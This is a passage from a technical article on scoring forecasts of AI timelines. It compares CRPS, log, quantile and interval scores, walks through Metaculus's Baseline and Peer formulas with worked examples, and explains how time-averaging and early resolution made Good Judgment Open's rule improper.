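where X and X′ are two dates drawn independently from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the event. The second is a credit for having spread the probability out. For D, this is 3.55 − 1.77 = 1.78 years, and for E it is 8.80 − 2.13 = 6.67 years. A forecaster who names a single date has no spread, so the CRPS is then the size of the miss.

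The CRPS is proper for the same reason as the RPS. It is strictly proper as long as the forecast has a finite mean, and some timeline forecasts don't have one. If someone gives a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives, the cumulative curve levels off at 90%. Once the event happens, the squared gap adds at least 0.01 to the score every year, so the CRPS is infinite. A question with a fixed range avoids this because the sum stops at the closing date.

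The targets with the largest numbers tend to dominate an average CRPS, as Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*. A question about the next twelve months can't produce a CRPS above one year, while E's CRPS on a single question was 6.67 years. For its 2023 analysis of AI questions, Metaculus rescaled every question's range to a length of 1. On that scale, D gets 0.089, E gets 0.333 and the flat forecast gets 0.093.

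### Scores for a few quantiles

Someone who has only a few quantiles, like the three that LEAP usually collects, can't calculate a log score, since quantiles don't fix the density at the outcome. A quantile score needs only the quantile and the outcome. If q is the date the forecaster gave for cumulative probability α, the score is

- 2α(y − q) if the event comes after q
- 2(1 − α)(q − y) if it comes before q.

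The score is in years, and lower is better. For a 75% quantile, each year the event falls after the forecast date adds 1.5 to the score, and each year it falls before adds 0.5. The penalty for a late event is larger because the forecaster said the event would probably come before that date.

The rule is proper because a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting the true α quantile. Moving q slightly later raises the penalty by 2(1 − α) per year of movement if the event comes before q, and lowers it by 2α per year if the event comes after. The expected increase and decrease are equal when (1 − α)F(q) = α(1 − F(q)), which means F(q) = α.

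| | D's date | D's score | E's date | E's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% quantile | January 2029 | 1.97 | April 2041 | 12.38 |
| Median | April 2030 | 2.69 | July 2042 | 9.50 |
| 75% quantile | July 2031 | 2.16 | October 2043 | 5.38 |
| Average | | 2.27 | | 9.08 |

The CRPS is the average of the quantile scores over every α from 0 to 1, so an average over three quantiles roughly approximates it. With nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, the averages are 1.97 for D and 7.33 for E, closer to the full CRPS values of 1.78 and 6.67.

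The interval score evaluates a middle range, from l to u, that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. The score is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome missed the range. For a middle 50% range, α is 0.5, so each year outside the range adds 4 to the score. D's range is 2.5 years wide and the event came 1.44 years after it ended, so D scores 2.5 + 5.75 = 8.25. E's range is just as wide but the event came 8.25 years before it began, so E scores 2.5 + 33 = 35.5. A forecaster could avoid the penalty for missing by giving an enormous range, but its width would add to the score. The score is proper because it equals the sum of the quantile scores of the two endpoints, divided by α.

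Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend the weighted interval score, which combines the error of the median with the interval scores of several ranges. With suitable weights, it equals the average of the quantile scores. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States. It used 23 quantiles, made up of the median and the ends of eleven ranges, which give far more detail about the tails than three quartiles do.

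### Should a near miss count?

D and E tie on the log score, but E's CRPS is almost four times as bad as D's. The log score is "local", meaning that it depends only on the density at the outcome, while the CRPS depends on the whole distribution. The log score is essentially the only smooth, proper local rule for continuous quantities.

Bosse and colleagues argue that distance should usually matter when people use forecasts to make decisions. Someone who used D to prepare for the milestone would probably have been ready a few years early, while someone who used E would probably have been caught unprepared, so it seems odd to give the two forecasts the same score.

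The argument for the log score is that only one outcome happens, so a forecast should be judged only by the probability it gave that outcome. Du also shows that the CRPS rewards a forecast whose median is near the outcome, even if the forecaster thought dates near the median were impossible, so it doesn't always reward putting probability near the outcome.

CRPS could favour a forecaster who expects AI to succeed either soon or much later, even if it succeeds in between. Suppose A puts 50% on 2026–2027 and 50% on 2042–2043. B's forecast is the same but eight years later, with 50% on 2034–2035 and 50% on 2050–2051. The event happens on 1 January 2035, in the middle of both A's gap and B's first period. A's CRPS is 3.83 years and B's is 4.08, so A scores better despite giving the outcome zero probability. The log score is minus infinity for A and ln 0.25 = −1.39 for B.

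The two rules also treat small probabilities differently. This table shows what would have happened if D had given less probability to dates outside the favoured period:

| D's probability outside the favoured period | Log score | CRPS in years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4.38 | 1.78 |
| 1% | −7.38 | 2.30 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | 2.33 |

Lowering the probability from 20% to 1% makes the density at the outcome twenty times smaller, which worsens D's log score by 3.0 and D's CRPS by about half a year. Lowering it from 1% to zero barely changes the CRPS, even though D now treats the event as impossible rather than unlikely.

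The log score's severity is useful when a neglected possibility could do great harm. Bosse and colleagues give the example of planning hospital beds, where too much caution may be better than too much confidence. But one careless forecast can ruin an average over hundreds of questions. A floor on the score limits that damage but can make the rule improper, as Bracher and colleagues point out about a US influenza forecasting contest that replaced every log score below −10 with −10. If an outcome would already score −10, a forecaster loses nothing by cutting its probability to zero and moving that probability to other outcomes.

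Du gives another example of how the two rules can disagree about overconfidence. In it, the right forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. One forecaster reports ten years and another reports two and a half, both with the correct centre. On average, the wide forecast does better under the log score (−3.35 against −3.84), but the narrow one does better under the CRPS (3.05 years against 3.28). Du warns that this doesn't show that wide or narrow forecasts generally score better under either rule. An honest forecast, with a standard deviation of five years, would still score best on average under both.

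### Why Metaculus uses log scores

In an essay about its current scoring system, Metaculus says it prefers log scores to Brier scores because they respond more to differences below 10% and above 90%, and one of its main goals is to forecast consequential events with probabilities in those ranges. For example, if an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9.

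Metaculus was less sure what to do for numbers and dates. It had always used local scores, which are a bit simpler. Many users found it strange that local scores give no credit for a near miss, but many also found it strange to give that credit when a forecast has two peaks. A user survey was fairly evenly split, so Metaculus kept local scores. It rescales the log score before showing it to users, and adds a little density across the whole range of every forecast so that nobody can score minus infinity.

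Metaculus's analysts also used the CRPS in the 2023 study of AI questions, because it can be compared with a Brier score. Replying to a reader, Metaculus said that local rules have more appealing theoretical properties but probably add noise in practice. The study compared the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts, with a more elaborate combination that pushed probabilities towards the extremes. The two did about equally well on the CRPS, but the elaborate one did worse on the log score. Metaculus attributed this mainly to overconfidence, which the push towards extremes had made worse and which the log score penalises more heavily than the CRPS does.

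For AI timelines, the log score seems the better main score. Much of the disagreement is about whether small probabilities of very early or very late dates deserve attention, and the CRPS barely changes when a forecaster leaves them out. Publishing the CRPS as well takes little extra work and shows how far off the forecasts were. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a contest in forecasting deaths in armed conflict, reports the log score as a complement to the CRPS.

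Neither score gives much information about the far tails. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution, another with a different kind of tail has an almost equally good expected score. This holds for proper scoring rules in general, under weak conditions. A long record of good scores might therefore not show whether someone's probabilities for the 22nd century were sensible.

### Years or log-years?

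An error of two years matters more when the event is three years away than when it is thirty years away, which is a reason to measure time on a logarithmic scale. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) similarly calculates the CRPS on the logarithms of case numbers, so that extreme forecasts during exponential growth don't dominate.

Let t be the number of years since 1 January 2025, so that the milestone arrives at t = 8. If time is measured as ln t instead of t, the density per log-year is t times the density per year. Every forecaster's density at the outcome is therefore multiplied by 8, and every log score rises by ln 8, or about 2.08, so the differences between forecasters stay the same. Du proves that these differences are unchanged under any smooth one-to-one change of scale.

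The CRPS changes less uniformly, because each squared gap is now divided by t before summing. A gap two years after the start counts ten times as much as an equal gap twenty years after.

| | Log score, years | Log score, log-years | CRPS, years | CRPS, log-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −4.38 | −2.30 | 1.78 | 0.27 |
| E | −4.38 | −2.30 | 6.67 | 0.56 |
| Flat forecast | −3.00 | −0.92 | 1.87 | 0.22 |

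D narrowly beats the flat forecast on the CRPS when time is measured in years, but loses to it in log-years, because D's largest gaps come before 2033, where the log scale gives them more weight. The ratio of E's CRPS to D's also falls from 3.7 to 2.1.

Du found the same kind of reversal when comparing two wind forecasts. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed. For speeds between 11.5 and 11.9, one forecast had the better CRPS for speed and the other had the better CRPS for power, although each forecast contained the same information on both scales. Either scale gives a proper score, so the organisers of a timeline tournament that uses the CRPS can reasonably choose log-years, provided they do so before anyone knows the outcome.

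### Five forecasters with known skill

In real tournaments, it is hard to check whether a score identifies the best forecaster, because nobody knows who that is. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, avoided this problem by simulating how long 10,000 products lasted before failing. Each lifetime was the sum of three random parts, which averaged three months, two months and one month.

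Five imaginary forecasters predicted every lifetime. Lucy knew only how lifetimes vary overall. Muli also knew the length of the first part for each product, and Hannah knew the lengths of the first two. All three made the best possible use of what they knew. Penny and Omar had the same information as Hannah but misjudged the average length of the last part, which Penny put at half a month and Omar at three months. Hannah should therefore come first, and Muli should beat Lucy.

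Taggart and colleagues compared the CRPS, the log score and the improper linear score, which is simply the density at the outcome. With signs arranged so that higher log and linear scores are better, the averages were:

| | CRPS in months | Log score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | 0.495 | −0.992 | 0.502 |
| Penny | 0.576 | −1.290 | 0.670 |
| Muli | 0.949 | −1.858 | 0.186 |
| Omar | 1.001 | −1.429 | 0.251 |
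| Lucy | 1.374 | −2.275 | 0.122 |

The CRPS and the log score both ranked Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy. The linear score ranked Penny first, even though Penny had the same information as Hannah and used it badly.

Penny won because short waits are the most common, and Penny overstated their probability. If z is the length of the last part in months, the true density is e⁻ᶻ and Penny's is 2e⁻²ᶻ. Penny's density is twice as high at z = 0 and stays higher until z reaches 0.69, which covers half of all cases. Averaged over all lifetimes, Penny's density at the outcome should be 2/3 and Hannah's 1/2, close to the simulated results. The log score should favor Hannah, with an average of −1 against Penny's ln 2 − 2 = −1.31, because Penny loses so much when the wait is long.

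The two proper rules ranked Muli and Omar differently. Muli came third on the CRPS and fourth on the log score, and Omar the reverse. Muli was perfectly calibrated but had less information, while Omar knew more but overestimated the length of the last part by a factor of three. The difference between them was statistically significant under both rules. A proper rule gives the right forecast the best score on average, but two proper rules can still rank imperfect forecasts in different orders. Without Hannah in the contest, the choice of rule could decide who wins, so organisers need to announce it before the forecasting begins.

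## How does Metaculus score a distribution?

Metaculus derives two scores from the log score, using published formulas that anyone can work out by hand. The Baseline score compares a forecast with one that spreads its probability evenly, and the Peer score compares the forecast with everyone else's on the same question.

Suppose Forecaster D from the previous section, who put 80% on 2028 through 2031, enters that forecast on a question whose range runs from 1 January 2025 to 1 January 2045. The milestone again arrives on 1 January 2033, a date to which D gave a density of 0.0125 per year. The calculation below gives the score at a single moment. Metaculus averages such scores over the life of the question.

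### From years to a common axis

Metaculus first rescales the range of every date or numeric question to an axis from 0 to 1. On D's question, 1 January 2033 is eight years into a twenty-year range, so it sits at 0.4. One unit of the axis is twenty years, so the density per unit is twenty times the density per year. D's density becomes 4 in the favoured period and 0.25 elsewhere.

A flat forecast inside the range has a density of 1 on this axis for every question, so Metaculus can use one formula for years, dollars and percentages. For example, *What will world real GDP growth per capita be* (RyanBeck, 2022) has a range from −5% to 10%, so one unit of the axis is 15 percentage points. The answer for 2023 was 3.47%, or 0.56 on the axis.

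According to the documentation for submitting forecasts to Metaculus, a forecast consists of 201 cumulative probabilities at evenly spaced points on the axis, which divide the range into 200 steps. On D's question each step is about five weeks long, and the forecast has no finer detail.

### The floor and the cap

The small density that Metaculus adds to every forecast is a uniform 0.01 on this axis. A guide to the programming interface of Metaculus includes code that adds it by shrinking the forecaster's own curve to 99% of its height and spreading the missing 1% evenly over the range. D's density at the outcome becomes

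0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.2575.

In the favoured period, the density falls from 4 to 3.97. The floor protects the forecaster from a very low score, and giving up 1% of the density for it lowers the Baseline score by only about half a point.

Metaculus sets a minimum on the probabilities in a forecast, whereas the influenza contest set one on the scores by replacing very bad ones with −10. On Metaculus, every step must contain at least 0.005% of the probability, even if the forecaster thinks those dates are impossible, so a forecaster can't gain by emptying an unlikely step and moving its probability elsewhere. The log score stays proper among the forecasts that the site accepts.

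Metaculus also limits how sharp a forecast can be. Its FAQ puts the highest allowed density at about 35, which a forecaster would reach on D's question by putting all the probability on a period of about seven months. The documentation for submitting forecasts gives a slightly looser limit of 20% of the probability in any one step, which is a density of 40.

### The Baseline score

For a date or numeric question,

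Baseline score = 100 × (ln f − ln b) / 2,

where f is the adjusted density at the outcome and b is the density of the flat forecast. If both ends of the range are closed, meaning that the outcome has to fall inside it, b is 1. At an open end the outcome can fall outside, and the flat forecast puts 5% there. This makes b equal to 0.95 with one open end and 0.9 with two.

D's question has two closed ends, so D scores 100 × ln(0.2575) / 2 = −68. If the milestone had arrived in July 2030, inside the favoured period, D would have scored 100 × ln(3.97) / 2 = +69.

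Metaculus gives +183 and −230 as the best and worst possible scores on these questions, and the formula reproduces both:

| Ends of the range | Score at a density of 35 | Score at a density of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Both closed | +178 | −230 |
| One open | +180 | −228 |
| Both open | +183 | −225 |

The best score is possible only on a question with two open ends, and the worst only on one with two closed ends, so no question allows both. With the looser limit of 40, the best score would be +190.

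Yes-or-no questions have a different formula:

Baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2,

where p is the probability given to the correct answer. Certainty would score +100 and a forecast of 50% scores 0. Because Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, the worst score is −897, almost four times as bad as the worst on a date question.

Metaculus chose the 2 in the date formula by experiment, so that date questions and yes-or-no questions would have similar average scores. In November 2023 both averages were +13. But the same score can correspond to very different forecasts on the two kinds of question. A score of +100 requires a perfect forecast on a yes-or-no question, whereas on a date question it requires a density 7.4 times that of the flat forecast, and higher scores are possible.

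### Outcomes outside the range

Early Metaculus questions had closed ranges. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* announced that ranges could have open ends, so that forecasters could put probability outside the range. The same update gave the standard forecast curve slightly thicker tails.

When the outcome falls outside the question's range, there is no density to score, so Metaculus scores the total probability placed beyond that end of the range, as it would for a yes-or-no question. For example, if the outcome comes after the last date, a forecaster who put 10% there is scored on that 10%.

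For this yes-or-no question, Metaculus probably compares the forecast with the 5% that the flat forecast puts beyond each open end. If it used the usual comparison of 50%, a forecaster who had put 0.1% there would score −897, far below the published minimum of −230 for these questions. With 5% and the date formula, the same forecaster would score 100 × ln(0.001 / 0.05) / 2 = −196, which is above the minimum.

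The score can jump at the end of the range. Suppose D's question had an open upper end, and a forecaster gave it a density of 0.25 in late 2044 and put 20% after the range. If the milestone arrived on 31 December 2044, the forecaster would score about −65. If it arrived two days later, the score would be 100 × ln(0.20 / 0.05) / 2 = +69. The difference comes from where the question writer ended the range, since the forecaster's skill is the same in both cases.

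### The Peer score

The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log score of each other forecaster on the question. As Metaculus prints it, the formula is

Peer score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ (ln p − ln pᵢ),

where p is the forecaster's own probability or density for the outcome, N is the number of other forecasters, and pᵢ is the figure for the i-th of them.

This formula doesn't match the published limits for date questions. A forecaster would get the highest possible score by being at the cap of 35 while all the others were at the floor of 0.01. The formula gives 100 × ln(35 / 0.01) = 816 for that case, but Metaculus gives the limits as ±408, which is half as large. So Metaculus must also divide Peer scores on these questions by 2, as it does with Baseline scores.

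For yes-or-no questions, the printed formula gives 100 × ln(0.999 / 0.001) = 691, which matches the current FAQ. The April 2024 version gave 996, which is the value with base-2 logarithms.

Suppose D and two other people forecast D's question. One spreads their probability evenly over the question's range, and the other, E, puts 80% on 2041 through 2044. The milestone arrives in July 2030.

| | Adjusted density | Log score | Baseline score | Peer score |
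|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3.97 | 1.379 | +69 | +103 |
| Flat forecaster | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| E | 0.2575 | −1.357 | −68 | −102 |

D's log score is 1.379 better than the flat forecaster's and 2.736 better than E's. The average lead is 2.057, and multiplying by 100 and dividing by 2 gives +103.

The three Peer scores add up to zero, as they do on every question. D's lead of 2.736 over E counts as +2.736 in D's score and −2.736 in E's, before both are divided by the same N, so the two cancel in the total. The differences between every other pair cancel in the same way.

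### What a Baseline score depends on

The flat forecast is a weak opponent, and how weak depends on the range. Suppose the milestone arrives on 1 January 2033, as in the first example, but the question writer chooses a later end for the range. D's belief stays the same, with no probability after 2044:

| Range of the question | D's adjusted density at the outcome | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2045 | 0.2575 | −68 |
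| 2025 to 2065 | 0.505 | −34 |
| 2025 to 2125 | 1.2475 | +11 |

On the hundred-year question, D does better than "chance" because the flat forecaster put most of their probability on dates after 2044. A positive Baseline score on an AI question with a very long range may therefore show little more than that the forecaster expected the event before the next century.

Easy questions also raise Baseline scores. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain gives the example of a question on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Everyone predicts 99.9% and gets a Baseline score of about +100 without showing any skill, but a Peer score of 0. Five such questions would add about 500 to a forecaster's total Baseline score and nothing to their total Peer score.

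Unlike the Peer score, the Baseline score doesn't depend on anyone else's forecast. Anyone who knows the range, the axis and the outcome can calculate it for a single forecaster. That makes it useful for tracking one person's results over many similar questions, provided the ranges are comparable.

### What a Peer score depends on

Peer scores adjust for difficulty because they compare forecasters on the same question. If an outcome surprises all the forecasters equally, they all score 0. The Peer score is therefore better for comparing people who answered different questions, but only if they faced opponents of similar skill.

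In the example with three forecasters, D's Peer score was +103 against one flat forecast and one very poor one. If two more people had entered exactly the same forecast as D, D's score would have been +51, even though D's forecast would have been just as accurate.

A forecaster who knows nothing can also get a good Peer score. If the milestone arrives on 1 January 2033, D and E each have a density of 0.2575 and the flat forecaster has a density of 1. D and E each get a Peer score of −34, while the flat forecaster gets +68 despite a Baseline score of 0.

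A forecaster can even get the best Peer score with a terrible forecast. Suppose one person's density at the outcome is 0.05 and everyone else's is 0.02, on a question with closed ends. That person's Peer score is +46, but their Baseline score is −150 and everyone else's is −196. A table of Peer scores alone would not show that the whole group had nearly ruled out what happened. This is a real danger for AI forecasters who read the same blogs and share the same assumptions, so anyone reporting their Peer scores should print the Baseline scores beside them.

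### A range from 2020 to 2200

The choice of axis matters a lot for the Metaculus question on weakly general AI. In raw data from Metaculus, the question's range is 179.8 years, from 27 March 2020 to 4 January 2200, and both ends are open. On a linear axis, each of the 200 steps would be 328 days long. Since a step can hold at most 20% of the probability, no forecast could put more than about 21% on any period of 345 days.

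The crowd's forecast in July 2026 put 25% probability on the 345 days between 23 September 2026 and 3 September 2027. The axis must therefore be stretched to give early years more room than late ones.

On a stretched axis, the position x of a date is

x = ln(1 + (r − 1)u) / ln r,

where u is the share of the range that lies before the date. The number r is how many times more calendar time a small piece of the axis covers at the end of the range than at the start. The example below uses r = 100, chosen for illustration. The first step is then about 15 days long and the last is just over four years.

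To convert a density per year to a density on the axis, multiply it by the number of years that one unit of the axis represents at that date. On the linear axis this is always 179.8. On the stretched one it is 8.4 + 4.6t, where t is the number of years since March 2020. A belief of 1% per year becomes:

| Date | Density on the linear axis | Density on the stretched axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2031 | 1.80 | 0.58 |
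| 1 January 2050 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| 1 January 2100 | 1.80 | 3.76 |

The flat forecast also changes, because it is flat along the axis rather than in years. Its median is 2110 on the linear axis and 2036 on the stretched one, so "better than chance" means beating a forecast with a median wait of ninety years in the first case and sixteen in the second.

Suppose the system arrives on 1 January 2031. The table shows the Baseline scores of forecasters who assigned different densities to that day. All columns except the last include the adjustments for the floor and the open ends.

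| Density at the actual date | Linear axis | Stretched axis | Stretched axis, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per year | +115 | +58 | +58 |
| 1% per year | +34 | −22 | −22 |
| 0.1% per year | −78 | −130 | −137 |
| 0.001% per year | −217 | −222 | −367 |
| 0 | −225 | −225 | Minus infinity |

The forecaster who gave 1% per year beats the flat forecast on the linear axis and loses to it on the stretched one.

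The floor makes no visible difference to the first two forecasters, but without it the one who gave 0.001% per year would lose another 145 points. With it, that forecaster scores only three points more than the one who gave the date no probability. Around 2031, the floor on the stretched axis equals about 0.017% per year, and the score hardly distinguishes between probabilities well below that level. The scores for 1% and 0.1% still differ by 108 points. Most serious disagreements about AI dates are over probabilities of that size or larger, so the floor seems a reasonable compromise.

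Peer scores depend much less on the axis. If only the 5% and 1% forecasters had taken part, the first would score about +80 and the second about −80 on either axis, because stretching multiplies both densities by the same number. The axis matters more for very small probabilities because of the floor. If only the forecasters who gave 1% and 0.001% had taken part, the first would score +251 on the linear axis but +200 on the stretched one.

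If no such system arrives by 2200, the score will depend only on the probability placed after that year. In September 2025 the crowd had put 2.2% there, which would score −41 if compared with 5%. Metaculus also showed 0.1% before March 2020, even though that date had passed, because 0.1% is the least a forecaster can put beyond an open end.

### The change in November 2023

Before November 2023, Metaculus ranked its users mainly by Metaculus points, which combined a score against a 50% forecast with a bet against every other forecaster. Both weights grew with the number of forecasters on the question. Under Metaculus's published formulas, they were 60 and 30 with 30 forecasters, and 120 and 150 with 930. The points were proper, but hardly anyone could tell what a total meant. The Baseline and Peer scores separate the two comparisons.

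Tournaments used the Relative score, which was

log₂ p − log₂ m,

where m is the median of the other forecasts. That median is very hard to beat, so most people had negative scores. Metaculus found that this discouraged them from entering tournaments. It also made it awkward to improve the way the site combined forecasts, since a better combination would have lowered everyone's Relative scores. The Peer score, an idea that Metaculus credits to Nuño Sempere, always averages zero across the forecasters on a question and doesn't use the combined forecast. The factor of 100 comes from a survey in which most users said they preferred scores that go up to 100.

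When Metaculus changed its scores, it announced that tournaments already under way would keep their original rules, and it moved the old scores to a separate part of each question's page. Anyone comparing AI forecasting records from before and after the change therefore has to check which score each record uses. For example, a zero on the old Relative score meant matching the median forecast, while a zero on the new Peer score means matching the average log score of the other forecasters, which is usually easier.

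## How is a forecast scored when it stands for months or years?

A question about AI can stay open for years, and forecasters may change their answers as often as they like. If only the last forecast counted, they could score well by waiting until the answer was nearly obvious. Metaculus has therefore averaged scores over time since 2016. According to Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016), the aim was to reward people for being right early and for as long as possible, rather than for "sneaking in with a prediction at the end".

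### A five-day question

Metaculus illustrates the method with a yes-or-no question that stays open for five days and resolves as yes. The forecaster ignores it on the first day and then makes three forecasts:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing forecast | None | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

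The forecaster made no change on day 4, so the 70% forecast from day 3 still counted. Day 1 had no forecast and scored 0, the same as a forecast of 50%, so anyone who expects to beat that score gives up expected points by waiting. The forecaster's coverage, the share of the question's lifetime with a forecast in place, was 80%.

Metaculus weights each forecast by exactly how long it stands, so one that stands for an hour counts one twenty-fourth as much as one that stands for a day. Raising the 80% forecast to 99% for the last hour would have added only a quarter of a point to the average.

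### When only a yes can come early

Many AI questions have a deadline, such as "Will an AI system do X before 2030?" One old question on RAND's forecasting site was whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public in 2023. Such a question can close early only if the answer is yes, because a no isn't certain until the deadline passes.

This causes trouble if a platform averages scores over only the days a question was open. Take a two-day question about an event that has a 20% chance of happening on day one. If it doesn't happen then, it has a 20% chance on day two. The true probability at the start is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. Let q be the forecaster's report for day one:

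| Outcome | Chance | Day one's share of the average | Brier score for day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens on day one | 0.20 | 1 | (1 − q)² |
| Happens on day two | 0.16 | ½ | (1 − q)² |
| Doesn't happen | 0.64 | ½ | q² |

The part of the expected score that depends on q is

0.20(1 − q)² + 0.08(1 − q)² + 0.32q² = 0.28(1 − q)² + 0.32q².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.28(1 − q) = 0.32q, so the best report is q = 0.28 / 0.60, or about 47%. The forecaster gains by overstating the probability, because an event on day one makes that day's forecast count double.

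The remedy is to fix the weights in advance. Each day gets a weight of ½, and if the event happens on day one, day two counts as zero. The expression becomes

½ × [0.36(1 − q)² + 0.64q²],

which is smallest at q = 0.36, the honest report. The log score would give the same two answers, as would any other strictly proper rule, because only the weights on yes and no have changed.

The temptation is much larger on long questions. Suppose an AI event has the same 36% chance of happening within three years, at a constant 1.2% or so per month, and the forecaster can change the report every month. If the platform averages over only the months the question was open, the best reports are:

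| | True probability | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year one | 36% | 73% |
| Start of year two | 26% | 36% |
| Start of year three | 14% | 16% |

A forecast of a date has the same problem. Suppose someone is sure that a milestone will come within three years and thinks each year equally likely. During the first year, they would get the best expected score by reporting 55% for year one, 27% for year two and 18% for year three, because the first year's forecast makes up the whole average if the milestone comes in year one but only a third of it if the milestone comes in year three. A platform that scored AI timelines this way would reward people for reporting earlier dates than they expect.

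Metaculus fixes the weight of each moment in advance by counting every moment between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero, which it calls score truncation. In its example, Alex has a 20% chance of losing a job this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. Without truncation, this forecast has an expected Baseline score of +36, while forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards has an expected score of +68. With truncation, the expected scores are +56 for the honest forecast and +48 for the other.

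### The flaw in Good Judgment Open's rule

Good Judgment Open used a rule without this protection. The rule averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the result by the participation rate, the share of days on which the person had a forecast standing. If a question planned for 100 days closed after 10, someone who had a forecast standing on all 10 days got a participation rate of 100% instead of 10%.

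Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved with a counterexample that the rule was not proper. In it, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. Otherwise it never happens, and the question closes after a year. The forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards, so the expected score is

0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q².

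The best report is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0346), or 74%, for an event that the forecaster thinks is 10% likely. In general, if p is the true probability and s is the early period's share of the planned length, the best report is

p / (p + (1 − p)s).

This approaches 100% as s gets smaller, however unlikely the event. Sempere and Lawsen also consider a 1% event that could happen only on the first day of a two-year question. They put the best report at 99.86%, but they entered 1 in the formula where 0.01 belongs. The correct figure is 88%, which is still far above 1%.

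Good Judgment Open ranks people by a relative score, which is their own score minus the crowd's. That doesn't help, because a forecaster has no control over the crowd's score.

It is harder to tell whether the flaw changed people's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office before 23 April 2021. The crowd's probability was too high at first and then fell, which is roughly the pattern the flawed rule would encourage. One question is weak evidence, since forecasters may have had other reasons to start high. Sempere and Lawsen don't think anyone exploited the flaw deliberately. They argue that people may pick up the habit from their scores without knowing why it raises them, and that people who already have the habit will rise in the rankings. Good Judgment recruited superforecasters from the top 2% of those rankings.

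The flaw may also have affected research on combining forecasts. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 75%. A researcher using such scores could conclude that pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100% makes them more accurate. Sempere and Lawsen guess that this effect was small. They also note that the Good Judgment Project beat its rivals by much more than the 10–20% that the flaw might explain.

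Good Judgment said it already knew about the problem. It had raised it with IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that sponsored the original tournament, but other participants voted against a correction. The private platform for superforecasters does have a proper scoring rule.

### Whether the platforms changed it

Good Judgment Open, the public site, seems to have kept the old rule. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in June 2024 and still online in December 2025, describes the same calculation. Questions about events "before" a date generally close as soon as the event happens, and the FAQ mentions no correction for this. The participation rate is now the percentage of "possible days" with a forecast standing. The rule would be proper if "possible days" meant all the days until the planned closing date, but nothing in the FAQ suggests that it does.

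Cultivate Labs, the software company that built Good Judgment Open's platform, also built the policy forecasting site CSET-Foretell, which became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in September 2024, still gives the relative Brier score as the measure of accuracy and mentions no new rule for early resolution. RAND has since closed the site but kept an archive of its rankings, which cover 298 scored questions. Anyone who uses those rankings as evidence of skill should check how many of the questions could have closed early.

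Sempere and Lawsen propose the same remedy as Metaculus. If a question resolves a tenth of the way through its planned life, the average score up to then should get a tenth of the full weight. They call this *not* truncating because they are referring to the participation rate, whereas Metaculus uses "truncating" to refer to the score. Both explain the remedy by treating each moment as a small separate question with a proper score. Forecasters get the best expected score on each question by reporting their true beliefs, so doing this also gives them the best expected total, provided nobody changes the weights after seeing the outcome.

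### The price of truncation

Truncation gives small scores to people who foresee an early breakthrough. Suppose a question on an AI milestone has a three-year deadline, and two people each make one forecast at the start and never change it:

| Forecast | Baseline score while the question is open | Final score if the milestone comes after three months | Final score if it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
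| 90% | +85 | +7 | −232 |
| 10% | −232 | −19 | +85 |

The first forecaster gets +7 for correctly predicting a breakthrough that the second thought unlikely. If three years had passed without one, the second would have got +85. New users of Metaculus complained about such results often enough that its FAQ has an entry called "Why did I get a small score when I was right?"

The effect can be even stronger on date questions with very long ranges. If such a question opened in 2020 and was due to close in 2200, but the event happened in 2030, a forecaster who averaged +100 over those ten years would score about +6.

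These small scores don't give anyone a reason to lie, but they let questions that run to their deadlines dominate a forecaster's total score. If AI progresses faster than most people expect, many questions will resolve early, and truncation will shrink both the gains of forecasters who expected this and the losses of those who didn't.

Ranking everyone afterwards by their average score over the days each question was open would be biased, even though nobody can change their forecasts by then. Over many questions like the two-day one, someone who always said 47% on day one would average 0.213, while someone who gave the true probability of 36% would average 0.220, which is worse.

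### Spot scores

A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one specified moment. Metaculus normally uses the moment when it reveals the Community Prediction. Until then, forecasters can't copy the crowd. Anyone without a forecast at that moment gets no spot score.

In the three-year example, if the chosen moment is in the first week, the forecaster who said 90% gets the full +85 and the one who said 10% gets the full −232, whether the milestone comes after 3 months or 35. The score is proper because the chosen forecast always has the same weight.

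The drawback is that forecasts at other times don't count, so people have no reason to think about the question until just before the chosen moment, or to update their forecasts afterwards. The organisers could announce several dates, such as every 1 January, and publish a separate score for each. They should not average each person's scores over only the dates before the resolution, because that would bring back the original flaw. In the two-day example, the two days would become two scoring dates.

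### Time-weighted Brier scores

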